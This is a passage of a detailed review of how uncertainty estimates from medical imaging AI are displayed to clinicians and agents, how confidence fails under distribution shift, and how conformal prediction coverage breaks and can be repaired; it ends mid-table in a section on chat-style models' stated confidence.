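Most medical AI systems show a doctor their output with a number, a colour or a warning, and the doctor decides. The display helps if the doctor relies on the software more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Many studies of such displays measure trust or speed instead. Both can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse, so the most useful studies compare the accuracy of decisions with and without the display.

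### Probabilities next to the scan

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Alongside each X-ray, the radiologists saw probabilities from CheXpert, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. CheXpert is a neural network that estimates the chance of each of 14 chest conditions. For each condition, they gave their own probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

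The software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the software's by 18.3%, but did not improve their average agreement with the expert panel. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average deviation from the panel by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the software when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. They also did better with it when they would have been unsure on their own, and worse when they would have confidently ruled the condition out.

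More information should not hurt someone who weighs it correctly. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

new log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the software) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds).

In a perfect combination, both weights are 1 and the software's evidence counts only for what it adds to the radiologist's own. The radiologists gave the software too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*), which alone would only have reduced the benefit. But they also treated the software's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

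This can do harm. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%, and the software also gives 30% because of the same shadow. The software has added no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 30%. But the odds at 30% are 3.9 times the odds at 10%, so a radiologist who treats the software's figure as new evidence multiplies the odds by 3.9 a second time and gets 62%. Giving the software half weight in the formula still produces 46%.

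The experiment had a strong design. The order of the conditions was random in most of it, and paying some radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. However, CheXpert dates from 2019, and the display showed the probability of disease without explicitly warning that the software might be wrong. Radiologists might also learn to combine the software's predictions with their own judgment better if they received regular feedback on their decisions.

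Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that displaying high confidence can reduce accuracy. They asked 28 clinicians to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from software that was right about 81% of the time. When the software showed a top probability below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when it showed no probability. When it showed 90% or more, their accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower, which the researchers attribute to overreliance.

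That last result is doubtful. In the same analysis, an 8.7-point fall in accuracy for low-confidence images was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.675), while the much smaller fall for high-confidence images was (*p* = 0.020). At least one of these figures is probably wrong. All the clinicians also went through the stages in the same order, and images on which the software has low confidence may be harder for people too. The study is better evidence that clinicians notice low confidence scores than that high scores make them less accurate.

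Clinicians sometimes barely respond to a model's displayed certainty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnoses. When they were shown the classifier's certainty, their ratings averaged 7.82 if that certainty was high and 7.69 if it was low. Without the display, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47.

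### A colour map for tumour contours

A model's uncertainty can be low along one edge of an organ and high along another, so a single number gives little information about the uncertainty of an outline. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested an uncertainty map in radiotherapy for prostate cancer in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*. Before treatment, an oncologist outlines the prostate, which the radiation should hit, and the rectum, which it should spare. Software can draw both outlines for the oncologist to correct.

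The researchers trained ten networks for each organ, each on a different nine-tenths of 434 past cases. Each network estimated the probability that each voxel, a small block of the three-dimensional scan, belonged to the organ. The uncertainty estimate was the standard deviation of the ten probabilities, which is zero if all the networks agree and about 0.5 if half give 0 and half give 1. The display used a color scale from blue for low uncertainty to red for high.

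Four experienced oncologists corrected the contours of 35 patients without the uncertainty map. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original contours again with the map. Median editing time per patient fell by 15%, 14% and 33% for three of them, or by 0.7 to 2 minutes. The fourth did not measure the time but estimated seven minutes per patient in both rounds.

The map had its clearest effect where uncertainty was lowest. The oncologists changed half as many voxels of the prostate contour there as before. Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain regions. Edits to the rectum showed no clear trend. As a group, the oncologists became slightly less confident in their final prostate contours, but one became more confident about both organs and another less confident about both. The oncologist who became less confident about both did not find the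 map helpful but worked 14% faster with it.

Fewer edits show that the oncologists relied more on the software, but the study had no independent reference contour, so it couldn't measure whether their contours improved. For one patient, an oncologist's prostate contour was closer to the software's in the second round. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap and is 1 for identical contours, rose from 0.91 to 0.98. The oncologist may have stopped making a needless change or a necessary one.

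The oncologists always edited without the map first, so practice and memory may explain part of the time saved. The rectum results are a partial check on this, because practice alone might have reduced edits there too. But the oncologists recorded one time for both organs, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from the map. A control group that edited the same scans twice without a map would have made it possible to tell.

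The software's contours were also very good to begin with. After the first round, the median Dice coefficient between the corrected and original contours was between 0.97 and 0.99. Leaving such contours alone is usually sensible, but the map can fail to flag an error. Any two of the ten networks shared eight-ninths of their training cases, so they could easily make the same mistake, which the map would then show in blue. One drawback raised in the oncologists' comments was that inexperienced colleagues may hesitate to edit outside the coloured regions. Researchers could test this by planting errors in blue regions and counting how many the oncologists correct with and without the map.

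*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports a crossover study in which nine physicians made 270 evaluations of AI contours on MRI scans. With uncertainty information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Among junior physicians, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. Higher trust would be an improvement if the contours deserved it, but these measures don't show whether the physicians caught more errors.

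### When the score is wrong too

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, tried to make uncertainty estimates more useful by showing where in an image the uncertainty comes from. Their model classifies blood cells, and a second network reconstructs each image from the features the classifier extracted. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. The uncertainty score is the sum of the reconstruction errors, with more weight on the parts of the image that matter most to the classification. These weighted errors can also be highlighted on the image to explain the score.

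Five medical experts answered nine questions each. They first saw the cell, the model's classification and its uncertainty score, and said whether they agreed. They then saw the explanation and said whether it changed their confidence in the model's answer. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to those six.

Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent overreliance. However, they chose three of the six wrong answers because their uncertainty scores were low, so an expert who followed those scores would have trusted the model more when it was wrong. The study also had no group without scores, and experts who saw no scores might have agreed with even more wrong answers.

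The explanations tended to raise experts' confidence in the model's correct answers and lower it in wrong answers with high uncertainty. For wrong answers with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong answer because the highlighted areas matched what they were unsure about. An explanation can therefore make a model seem more competent even when its answer is wrong. The study had five experts and nine images, too few to estimate how often this happens.

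### A yes/no warning for an AI agent

Hospitals may also pass a model's output to an AI agent, a language model that can order tests or ask for a review. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could use uncertainty estimates from a classifier that checks chest X-rays for eight findings, such as fluid around a lung. They ran the classifier 30 times on each image with Monte Carlo dropout and used the spread of its outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

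An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then handled 500 cases. For each finding, it could accept the classifier's answer or escalate, for example by ordering a CT scan or a second reading by a radiologist. In a 2×2 design, the agent received either raw numbers or a yes/no warning of elevated error risk, and both were based on either the classifier's prediction alone or the prediction and the dropout spread.

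Adding the dropout spread to the prediction raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors from 0.74 to 0.77. How the information was presented mattered more. The agent escalated 63% of the classifier's errors when it saw the prediction and dropout spread as raw numbers, and 79% when it saw a warning based on them. A warning based on the prediction alone also increased the share of errors escalated, by 11 percentage points.

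The researchers called a finding unreliable if its dropout spread was above the median. Among these findings, the agent accepted a wrong answer 8.5% of the time with raw numbers and 2.7% with the warning. But with the warning it also escalated more of them, 84% instead of 66%. If these are all percentages of the unreliable findings, the agent accepted 34% of them with raw numbers, and a quarter of those were wrong. With the warning, it accepted 16%, and about a sixth were wrong. Roughly three-quarters of the drop in wrong answers accepted therefore came from accepting fewer findings, and the rest from better choices about which to accept.

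For every 100 unreliable findings, the warning led to 18 more escalations and about six fewer accepted errors, or about three extra reviews per error avoided. If the reviews are reliable, the warning is still worthwhile whenever an error is more than three times as bad as an extra review.

Hauke and colleagues argue that the agent had the same information in both forms and failed to interpret the raw numbers, but the warning also drew on labelled cases. They fitted a statistical model to those cases to learn how prediction and spread relate to errors, then used the same cases to choose a threshold for the warning. The agent with raw numbers got only the prediction, the spread and a few reference values for the spread. A fairer test would also have given an agent the fitted error probability and the threshold. Newer language models might make better use of the raw numbers.

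A yes/no warning also hides a judgement about how the cost of a review compares with the cost of an error. Hauke and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct answers flagged. With an ideal error detector, this rule flags every finding whose error probability is above the average, so if the classifier is wrong on 10% of findings, the limit is 10%. Under the cost rule for deferral, that limit is right only if a review costs a tenth as much as an error. A hospital with no radiologist on duty at night might need a higher limit, while a well-staffed hospital might need a lower one.

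The warning also looks the same whether the risk of error is 11% or 90%, and it doesn't indicate the cause. A doctor needs to know the cause to decide whether to retake a blurred X-ray or consult a specialist about an unfamiliar disease. A system could show the warning first and give the percentage and likely cause on request, but the experiment did not test this.

No clinicians took part, so the result may not carry over to people. Rogowski and colleagues cite a survey in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a two-level uncertainty map to a continuous colour scale, but this preference doesn't show that they would catch more errors with the simpler map.

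### Lists of possible answers

Conformal prediction shows uncertainty in another way, as a set of possible diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports that people can use such sets effectively. It also criticises an earlier test in which the experimenters hand-picked images to highlight cases where the model's single best answer was wrong, which favours the sets. However, the paper is about human decision makers in general, so it does not establish a benefit for doctors reading scans.

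Another problem is that the best use of a prediction set is not well defined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. Suppose the set for a skin lesion contains "benign mole" and "melanoma". A doctor might monitor the lesion if the chance of melanoma is 2% and remove it at once if the chance is 60%, but the set is the same in both cases. The doctor can put a calibrated probability directly into the cost rule, but needs a further rule to act on a set, such as always acting on the most dangerous diagnosis it contains.

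Sets can also mislead by including too many classes. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared the sets from three conformal methods with the labels that several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class, but often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. The coverage guarantee doesn't prevent this, because adding a wrong class to a set doesn't reduce its coverage.

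A randomised experiment with radiologists suggests that showing extra answers can do harm, although it used no conformal sets. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different formats for a language model's advice over 2,020 assessments. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary on the site HealthManagement, a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are used to working with such lists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses.

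### Using the doctor's uncertainty instead

Software can be most useful where doctors are unsure. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) compared physicians with a model for detecting acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury, on chest X-rays. Physicians were very unsure about 5.6% of the images on average, and on those the model was right 79% of the time and the physicians 63%. The model's predictions were uncertain for 20.8% of the images, and on those the physicians were right 70% of the time and the model 60%. Only 1.7% of the images were uncertain for both.

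In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 breast screening exams, 60 of which showed cancer. They gave a first assessment of each exam, saw the areas that AI software had marked and its risk score, and could then revise their assessment. The researchers treated an exam as uncertain if the radiologist labelled it incomplete or probably benign, and later calculated what would have happened if the software had decided those exams.

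The size of the benefit depends on how the uncertain labels count. If the comparison disregards them, sensitivity rises from 54.8% for the unaided radiologists to 70.5%. If it includes them, the rise is only from 67.3% to 70.5%, which could be due to chance. The improvement in specificity, the share of healthy exams correctly classified, is clearer. With the uncertain labels included, it rose from 87.3% to 91.1%, while merely showing radiologists the software's output left it slightly lower, at 86.5%. (The abstract mistakenly gives the 91.1% to another strategy, which takes the more suspicious of the two opinions and had a specificity of 81.5%.)

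No radiologist worked under this arrangement. Radiologists might label more exams uncertain if they knew the software would settle those exams. The researchers also left out exams that experts originally called probably benign, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. One exam in five showed cancer, far more than in real screening. More experienced radiologists might also benefit less.

The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues suggests something similar. They used its results to calculate the best way to handle each case, given the software's prediction, the cost of errors and the cost of a radiologist's time. The options were the software alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the software's prediction. For most cases, one of the first two was best. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own judgment, the third option would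 have been best for many more cases.

The evidence therefore better supports using uncertainty to decide who handles a case than showing a probability beside every scan. A yes/no warning is also promising, especially if it appears after the doctor has formed an opinion. The safety net in the German screening study caught extra cancers this way, although it marked exams that looked suspicious, not ones where the software's predictions were uncertain. Colour maps may save time when contours are already good, but a hospital should first test whether its staff still correct errors in the areas marked as certain. Prediction sets need trials with doctors before a hospital relies on them.

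## When is a medical imaging model confident and wrong?

Silent failures are wrong predictions that pass a deferral gate because the model's confidence is high. They become more common when a hospital's images differ from the training images. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) distinguish three kinds of difference in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. A corruption shift is an image flaw such as blur or wrong brightness. An acquisition shift comes from another hospital's scanners and protocols. A manifestation shift comes from a form of disease absent from the training images.

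The patients can differ too. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third dataset.

### Why confidence stays high

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a score for each class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. Suppose a skin lesion gets logits of 2 for "benign" and 0 for "malignant", which softmax turns into 88% confidence. If an image unlike anything in the training data produces features that are each three times as large, the logits become 6 and 0 (ignoring constant terms), and confidence rises to 99.8%.

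Features can also change without affecting the confidence. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two public chest X-ray networks that have 1,024 features per image. The researchers studied five outputs, each based on a weighted sum of the features, so the features can change in 1,019 independent directions without altering any of those outputs. The researchers made six such changes. A monitor that tracked the features detected all six, and a monitor that tracked the outputs detected none.

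*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes a similar blind spot in softmax confidence. Its proposed remedy also checks whether the features are typical of the predicted class. This matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 comparisons under distribution shift. Those comparisons used general photographs, so the method still needs testing on scans.

A shift can also make one class look like another. In the benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, some malignant skin lesions from a cancer centre in New York were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The model classified them as benign with high confidence. Their features lay among those of benign lesions, so a check for unusual features would probably have missed them too.

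### A threshold that failed at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network still ranked patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) above most others, with an AUROC of 0.83. But it flagged only 0.8% of oedema cases, or one case in 121, down from 42% at the original hospital, because nearly all the scores now fell below the old threshold. Because the network could still rank patients, a new threshold could catch many of the missed cases, and the researchers advise hospitals to set one on a local sample before use.

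Confidence, measured as the distance from the threshold, was only modestly good at identifying false alarms, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one network's flags reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

Heatmaps that highlight the image areas behind a prediction barely helped detect errors. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, and heatmaps for wrong flags usually looked as plausible as those for correct ones. In Hanoi, adding this measure made error detection worse for one network, because plausible heatmaps there tended to accompany wrong answers. Other ways of summarising heatmaps might do better. Some apparent errors at the original hospital may be mistakes in its labels, which came from written reports.

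### Nine confidence scores under shift

Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four tasks. The scores included plain softmax confidence, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout and an extra network output trained to signal likely errors. The researchers corrupted some images and held back those from particular hospitals, laboratory batches or forms of disease for testing.

The table gives the selective risk in percent, averaged over all acceptance rates. In each cell, the first number is for plain softmax and the second is for the best of the nine scores in that column.

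| Task | No shift | Corrupted images | New site or batch | Unseen form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 / 14.4 | 18.6 / 17.9 | 23.1 / 22.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 49.3 / 45.5 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 / 7.5 | 55.6 / 54.3 | 32.4 / 31.8 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 / 4.0 | 8.2 / 7.1 | not tested | 12.1 / 11.5 |

The alternatives to softmax confidence bring only small gains under distribution shift, even with the best score chosen after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in their favor. Softmax confidence averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs did best overall, but no score reliably prevented silent failures.

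The skin-lesion model did well until it was tested on lesion types missing from its training data. Its average risk then rose to 49%, about the same as random guessing on a two-class task. Some of the new benign lesions had the rough skin and irregular shapes of the malignant lesions in the training data.

A good result on one shift did not carry over to similar ones. One score was the best for skin images from New York but did poorly on images from Barcelona. Monte Carlo dropout helped with brightened chest X-rays and hurt with darkened ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method chosen from a single external test will work elsewhere.

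Problems also arise without distribution shift. *Failure detection in medical image classification*, an earlier benchmark of nine confidence scores on six datasets, tested models on the kind of data they had trained on, and no advanced method consistently beat the plain softmax score either.

### From voxels to one score per scan

A segmentation model gives a confidence for every voxel, but a hospital usually has to accept or reject the whole outline. Averaging the voxel confidences can mislead. Suppose a scan has a million voxels. A correct outline of a large liver might have 40,000 uncertain voxels along its edge, each with an entropy of 0.5 bits, for an average of 0.02 bits over the scan. A completely wrong outline of a small tumour might have 2,000 voxels with an entropy of 1 bit, for an average of 0.002 bits, so it would appear ten times less uncertain than the correct one.

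*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared several alternatives on six datasets, most of which included shifts such as new hospitals or scanner makers. Some methods ignored the edge of the outline or used only the least confident patch. Others trained a second model to predict the outline's quality from the confidence map. These trained methods helped on most datasets but failed badly on prostate scans, which had only 26 training cases.

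The most reliable method scored each scan by how closely five networks agreed, without using voxel confidences. Each network outlined the organ or tumour. For each of the ten pairs of outlines, the researchers computed the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. The confidence score was the average of these ten coefficients.

On the kidney and COVID-19 datasets, this method raised the average Dice coefficient of accepted scans by more than 0.1 compared with averaging one network's voxel confidences. Part of that gain comes from the ensemble's better outlines. Monte Carlo dropout with the same pairwise comparison was a close second and requires training only one network.

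Zenk and colleagues also tested a score for how far a scan's features are from those of the training scans. It was the best method on most datasets for recognising scans from a new source, but not for finding bad outlines, since many unfamiliar scans get good outlines and some familiar ones don't.

Networks can also agree on an error. In one kidney scan, all the networks marked an extra kidney and masses outside the kidneys, so the error had a high confidence score. When a model misses a structure entirely, there is no outlined region from which to compute a score, and *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) counts these cases separately as undetectable failures. Software could raise an alarm when a model outlines no liver, but not when it outlines no tumour, because most patients may not have one.

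### Liver scans from 69 sites

*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on a model already in use at a cancer centre. The test used 400 scans from the centre's database and 100 from an external database covering 69 sites in seven countries. An outline counted as a failure if at least two of three readers judged that it needed major edits, and there were only 18 failures.

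Softmax confidence detected nine of them, and the researchers' own variant of the pairwise comparison detected all 18. This variant measures the share of each outline's surface within 2 mm of the other outline, because a large organ can have a high Dice coefficient despite errors at its edge. The deployed model already ran five networks, so the comparison needed little extra computation.

The method also flagged about 68 good outlines, so only about one flag in five was a true failure. Eighteen detections out of 18 are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 82%. (The paper's interval of 100% to 100% comes from resampling the same 18 successes, so it understates the uncertainty.)

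Setting the threshold required a separate set of 400 scans, in which a single radiologist had labelled 52 failures. On the test scans, the same radiologist found two to three times as many failures as the majority did. That stricter standard may have made the threshold too sensitive and added to the false alarms. A hospital may need to label scans and set the threshold again whenever it updates the model.

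Other studies from 2026 look for warnings that need fewer resources. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), simulated scanner artefacts barely changed one network's confidence on brain tumour scans, but raised the disagreement among three networks by 23% to 31%. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) gets a similar signal from one network by replacing the brightness and contrast patterns in its internal features with those of training scans. The variation in the outlines this produced detected failures as well as a three-network ensemble did. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) compares the scan and its outline with a labelled reference set. This method needs no access to the model, so it suits commercial software, and its results were competitive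 with the pairwise method on prostate and hippocampus scans.

### How conformal coverage breaks

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated the prediction sets with 1,000 images. Coverage matched its target on new images from those clinics, but not on images from two others. It also missed the target on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportion of tumour images.

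A change in the mix of cases is enough to push coverage below the guaranteed level, because the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases have a common condition and 100 have a rare one. If the prediction sets contain the truth for 95% of the common cases and 45% of the rare ones, 855 + 45 = 900 sets are correct, which is 90% coverage. At a specialist hospital where half the patients have the rare condition, coverage would be only 70%, even if every image looked just like those in the calibration data.

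In the skin-lesion data that Mehrtens and colleagues used, overall coverage was on target, but coverage was above target only for ordinary moles and below target for every other class, including melanoma.

Shifts in the images and in the mix of cases often occur together. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) graded diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. Coverage was close to target on data like the training set. On one external dataset, a standard method with a 90% target reached only 63%. On another, where severe disease made up 18% of cases instead of 5%, the same method covered 75% of severe cases against a 95% target. Restricting the prediction sets to adjacent grades raised this to 94.5%, but the average set then contained three of the five grades.

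Wider prediction sets can give some warning of a shift, but not enough to make the remaining answers safe. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell from 90% to 84% on images from other devices. A separate deferral gate accepted 12% of images, down from 32%, but selective risk still rose from 2% to 7%.

### What each repair needs

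The most direct fix is to recalibrate the model at each site. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* did the same with 1,000 external blood-cell images and reached 90.2% coverage against a 90% target. This requires labelling new cases at every site, and probably again after a change of scanner.

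Recalibration makes a model's prediction sets more reliable but doesn't improve the model itself. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, one network's coverage at a new site rose from 75% to 95% after calibration on a labelled tenth of the local images, but the share of sets with a single answer fell from 95% to 21%. Doctors there would have to settle most cases themselves. The labels might be more useful for retraining the model.

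**Weighting the calibration cases** can work with unlabelled images from the new site. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) trains a classifier to tell new scans from calibration scans. If it gives a calibration scan a probability *p* of being new, the weight of that scan is

weight = (number of calibration scans / number of new scans) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With equal numbers of calibration scans and new scans, a calibration scan with *p* = 80% gets a weight of 4 and one with *p* = 20% gets a weight of 1/4. The weighted scores then determine the conformal threshold, so the calibration scans that most resemble the new ones influence it most.

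*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that this requires the same image to have the same chance of each diagnosis at both sites. It also requires calibration cases similar to the new ones. If no calibration scan resembles those from a new scanner, there is nothing to give more weight to. *COMPASS* (2025) adds that the guarantee is only approximate in practice, because it depends on how accurately the weights reflect the shift. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* tested weighting on pancreatic cancer subtypes, using data other than images, and reports 84.7% coverage both with and without it, against a target of 95%.

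If only the mix of diagnoses changes, a hospital can calculate the weights from its patient records. In the example above, rare cases rise from 10% to 50% of patients, so each rare calibration case would count five times and each common one 0.56 times. This restores average coverage to 90%, though coverage can still differ between the two conditions.

**Calibrating each group separately** deals with that difference. If coverage is 90% within every diagnosis, the average stays at 90% for any mix of diagnoses, as long as the images within each diagnosis look the same as before. But this needs enough cases of each diagnosis. Hasan and colleagues had 366 calibration images. If 5% of them showed severe disease, there would be about 18 severe cases. With 18 cases, the conformal formula for 90% coverage uses the highest score as the threshold, so one odd image could set the threshold for all severe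 cases.

For groups defined by traits such as age or ethnicity, the hospital must also know each patient's group. Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, object that the groups that matter may be unknown, and that protecting the hardest group can make the prediction sets larger for everyone. Their method learns overlapping groups from how the scores behave, so that similar cases share calibration data. In their experiments, it narrowed the coverage gaps without generally enlarging the sets, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average across patients.

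### Using coverage as an alarm

A hospital knows what coverage the guarantee should give, so it can investigate when coverage falls below that level. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested this on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. When only the scanner was new, the difference between its predictions and the calibration data was detectable after 49 biopsies. When both the laboratory and the scanner were new, it was detectable after 10 biopsies in one hospital and 12 in another.

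Smaller shifts take longer to detect. Suppose a hospital checks 50 cases and raises an alarm if at least 10 of the prediction sets omit the true diagnosis. If coverage is still 90%, the alarm goes off by chance about 2.5% of the time. It goes off about 96% of the time if coverage has fallen to 70%, but only about 21% of the time if coverage has fallen to 85%. A drop confined to a small group of patients would be even harder to detect.

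The check also requires true diagnoses, so a hospital that lets software clear scans would need radiologists to read a random sample of them. Monitoring the size of the prediction sets doesn't require diagnoses, but it can miss the problem. In the retinal study, before local calibration, the network with 75% coverage still gave a single answer for 95% of images.

Monitors based on image features also need no diagnoses, but they often raise alarms for harmless changes. In experiments by Badea and colleagues, such a monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the altered image sets, and also for the changes that had no effect on the model's outputs.

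Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the inputs, in the mix of diagnoses and in the relation between the two. A hospital can correct for a new mix of diagnoses by reweighting, but it needs newly labelled cases if the same image now indicates a different diagnosis.

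## Can a doctor act on the confidence that a chat-style model states?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. A doctor can show it an MRI slice and ask whether there is a tumour, with a confidence from 0 to 100. The reply might be "Yes, 95". Any chat-style model can produce such a number, but it does not calculate the number the way a classifier calculates a softmax probability.

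The model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, such as a word or part of a number. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. If it picks "Yes" and that token had a probability of 0.7, the 0.7 is an uncertainty estimate, which software can read if the provider gives access. For an answer of several tokens, *EVADE* (2026) uses the geometric mean of their probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. If the model also states a confidence of "95", it generates that number as a likely continuation of the reply, and nothing forces the number to match the 0.7. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) argues that deferral rules based on stated confidence behave unpredictably because the stated number is not the probability of the decision.

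The confidence that a chat-style model states may not refer to the chance that its answer is right. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* reports a test of older models on children's wrist X-rays. GPT-4o mostly gave high numbers with "yes" answers and low numbers with "no" answers, as if the number were the chance of a fracture. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images.

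### A deferral gate for brain scans

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, tested whether a gate could use stated confidence to decide which answers to accept. They showed 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the slices, 1,206 came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 came from 100 healthy volunteers. Each model classified every slice by whether it showed a tumour or gross abnormality, and stated its confidence.

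No model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 70% on the patients' slices, where guessing gives 50%. MedGemma-4B, a model with medical training, missed more than half of the lesions, yet its stated confidence averaged 95%.

The researchers tested whether each model's most confident answers were reliable. They tried every possible confidence threshold on the patients' slices and looked for the largest set of answers with an acceptable error rate. No threshold for any model gave a set with at most 5% errors. With 10% errors allowed, the largest set covered 24.4% of the slices for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5% for every other model. With 20% allowed, it covered 57.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, 48.3% for Gemma-4-12B, about 3% for two models, and none for the other four.

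The researchers chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right, so a gate used in practice would probably do worse. The failure at 5% is therefore strong evidence against relying on these models' confidence for this task. But the models were small, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and saw one slice at a time, while a radiologist would look through the whole scan and compare several types of image.

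The reference labels were also imperfect. They came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of MRI, so a lesion might be invisible on the slice a model saw. The researchers repeated the test with four models on large lesions and on negative slices at least 10 mm from any outlined area, and again no threshold met the 5% target.

Stated confidence also gave little warning that the models were more likely to miss small lesions. Qwen3.6-27B found the largest lesions at nearly twice the rate of the smallest, but its average confidence was 96% for the largest and 95% for the smallest.

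### Confidence in "yes" and confidence in being right

Gemma-4-12B stated an average confidence of about 97% when it answered "yes" and 90.5% when it answered "no", whether or not the answer was right. This difference alone can make its confidence look informative or misleading, depending on the mix of patients.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate this effect from any real ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They start from the covariance between confidence and correctness, which is positive if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. It splits exactly into two parts:

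covariance = answer part + within-answer part.

If *q* is the share of "yes" answers, the answer part is

*q*(1 − *q*) × (mean confidence of "yes" − mean confidence of "no") × (share of "yes" answers that are right − share of "no" answers that are right).

The within-answer part is the weighted average of the covariance among the "yes" answers (weight *q*) and the covariance among the "no" answers (weight 1 − *q*). It is positive if right answers have higher confidence than wrong answers of the same kind.

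For Gemma-4-12B, the answer part works out as follows.

| | Healthy volunteers | Glioma patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 47.5% | 51.9% |
| "Yes" answers that are right | 0% | 82.6% |
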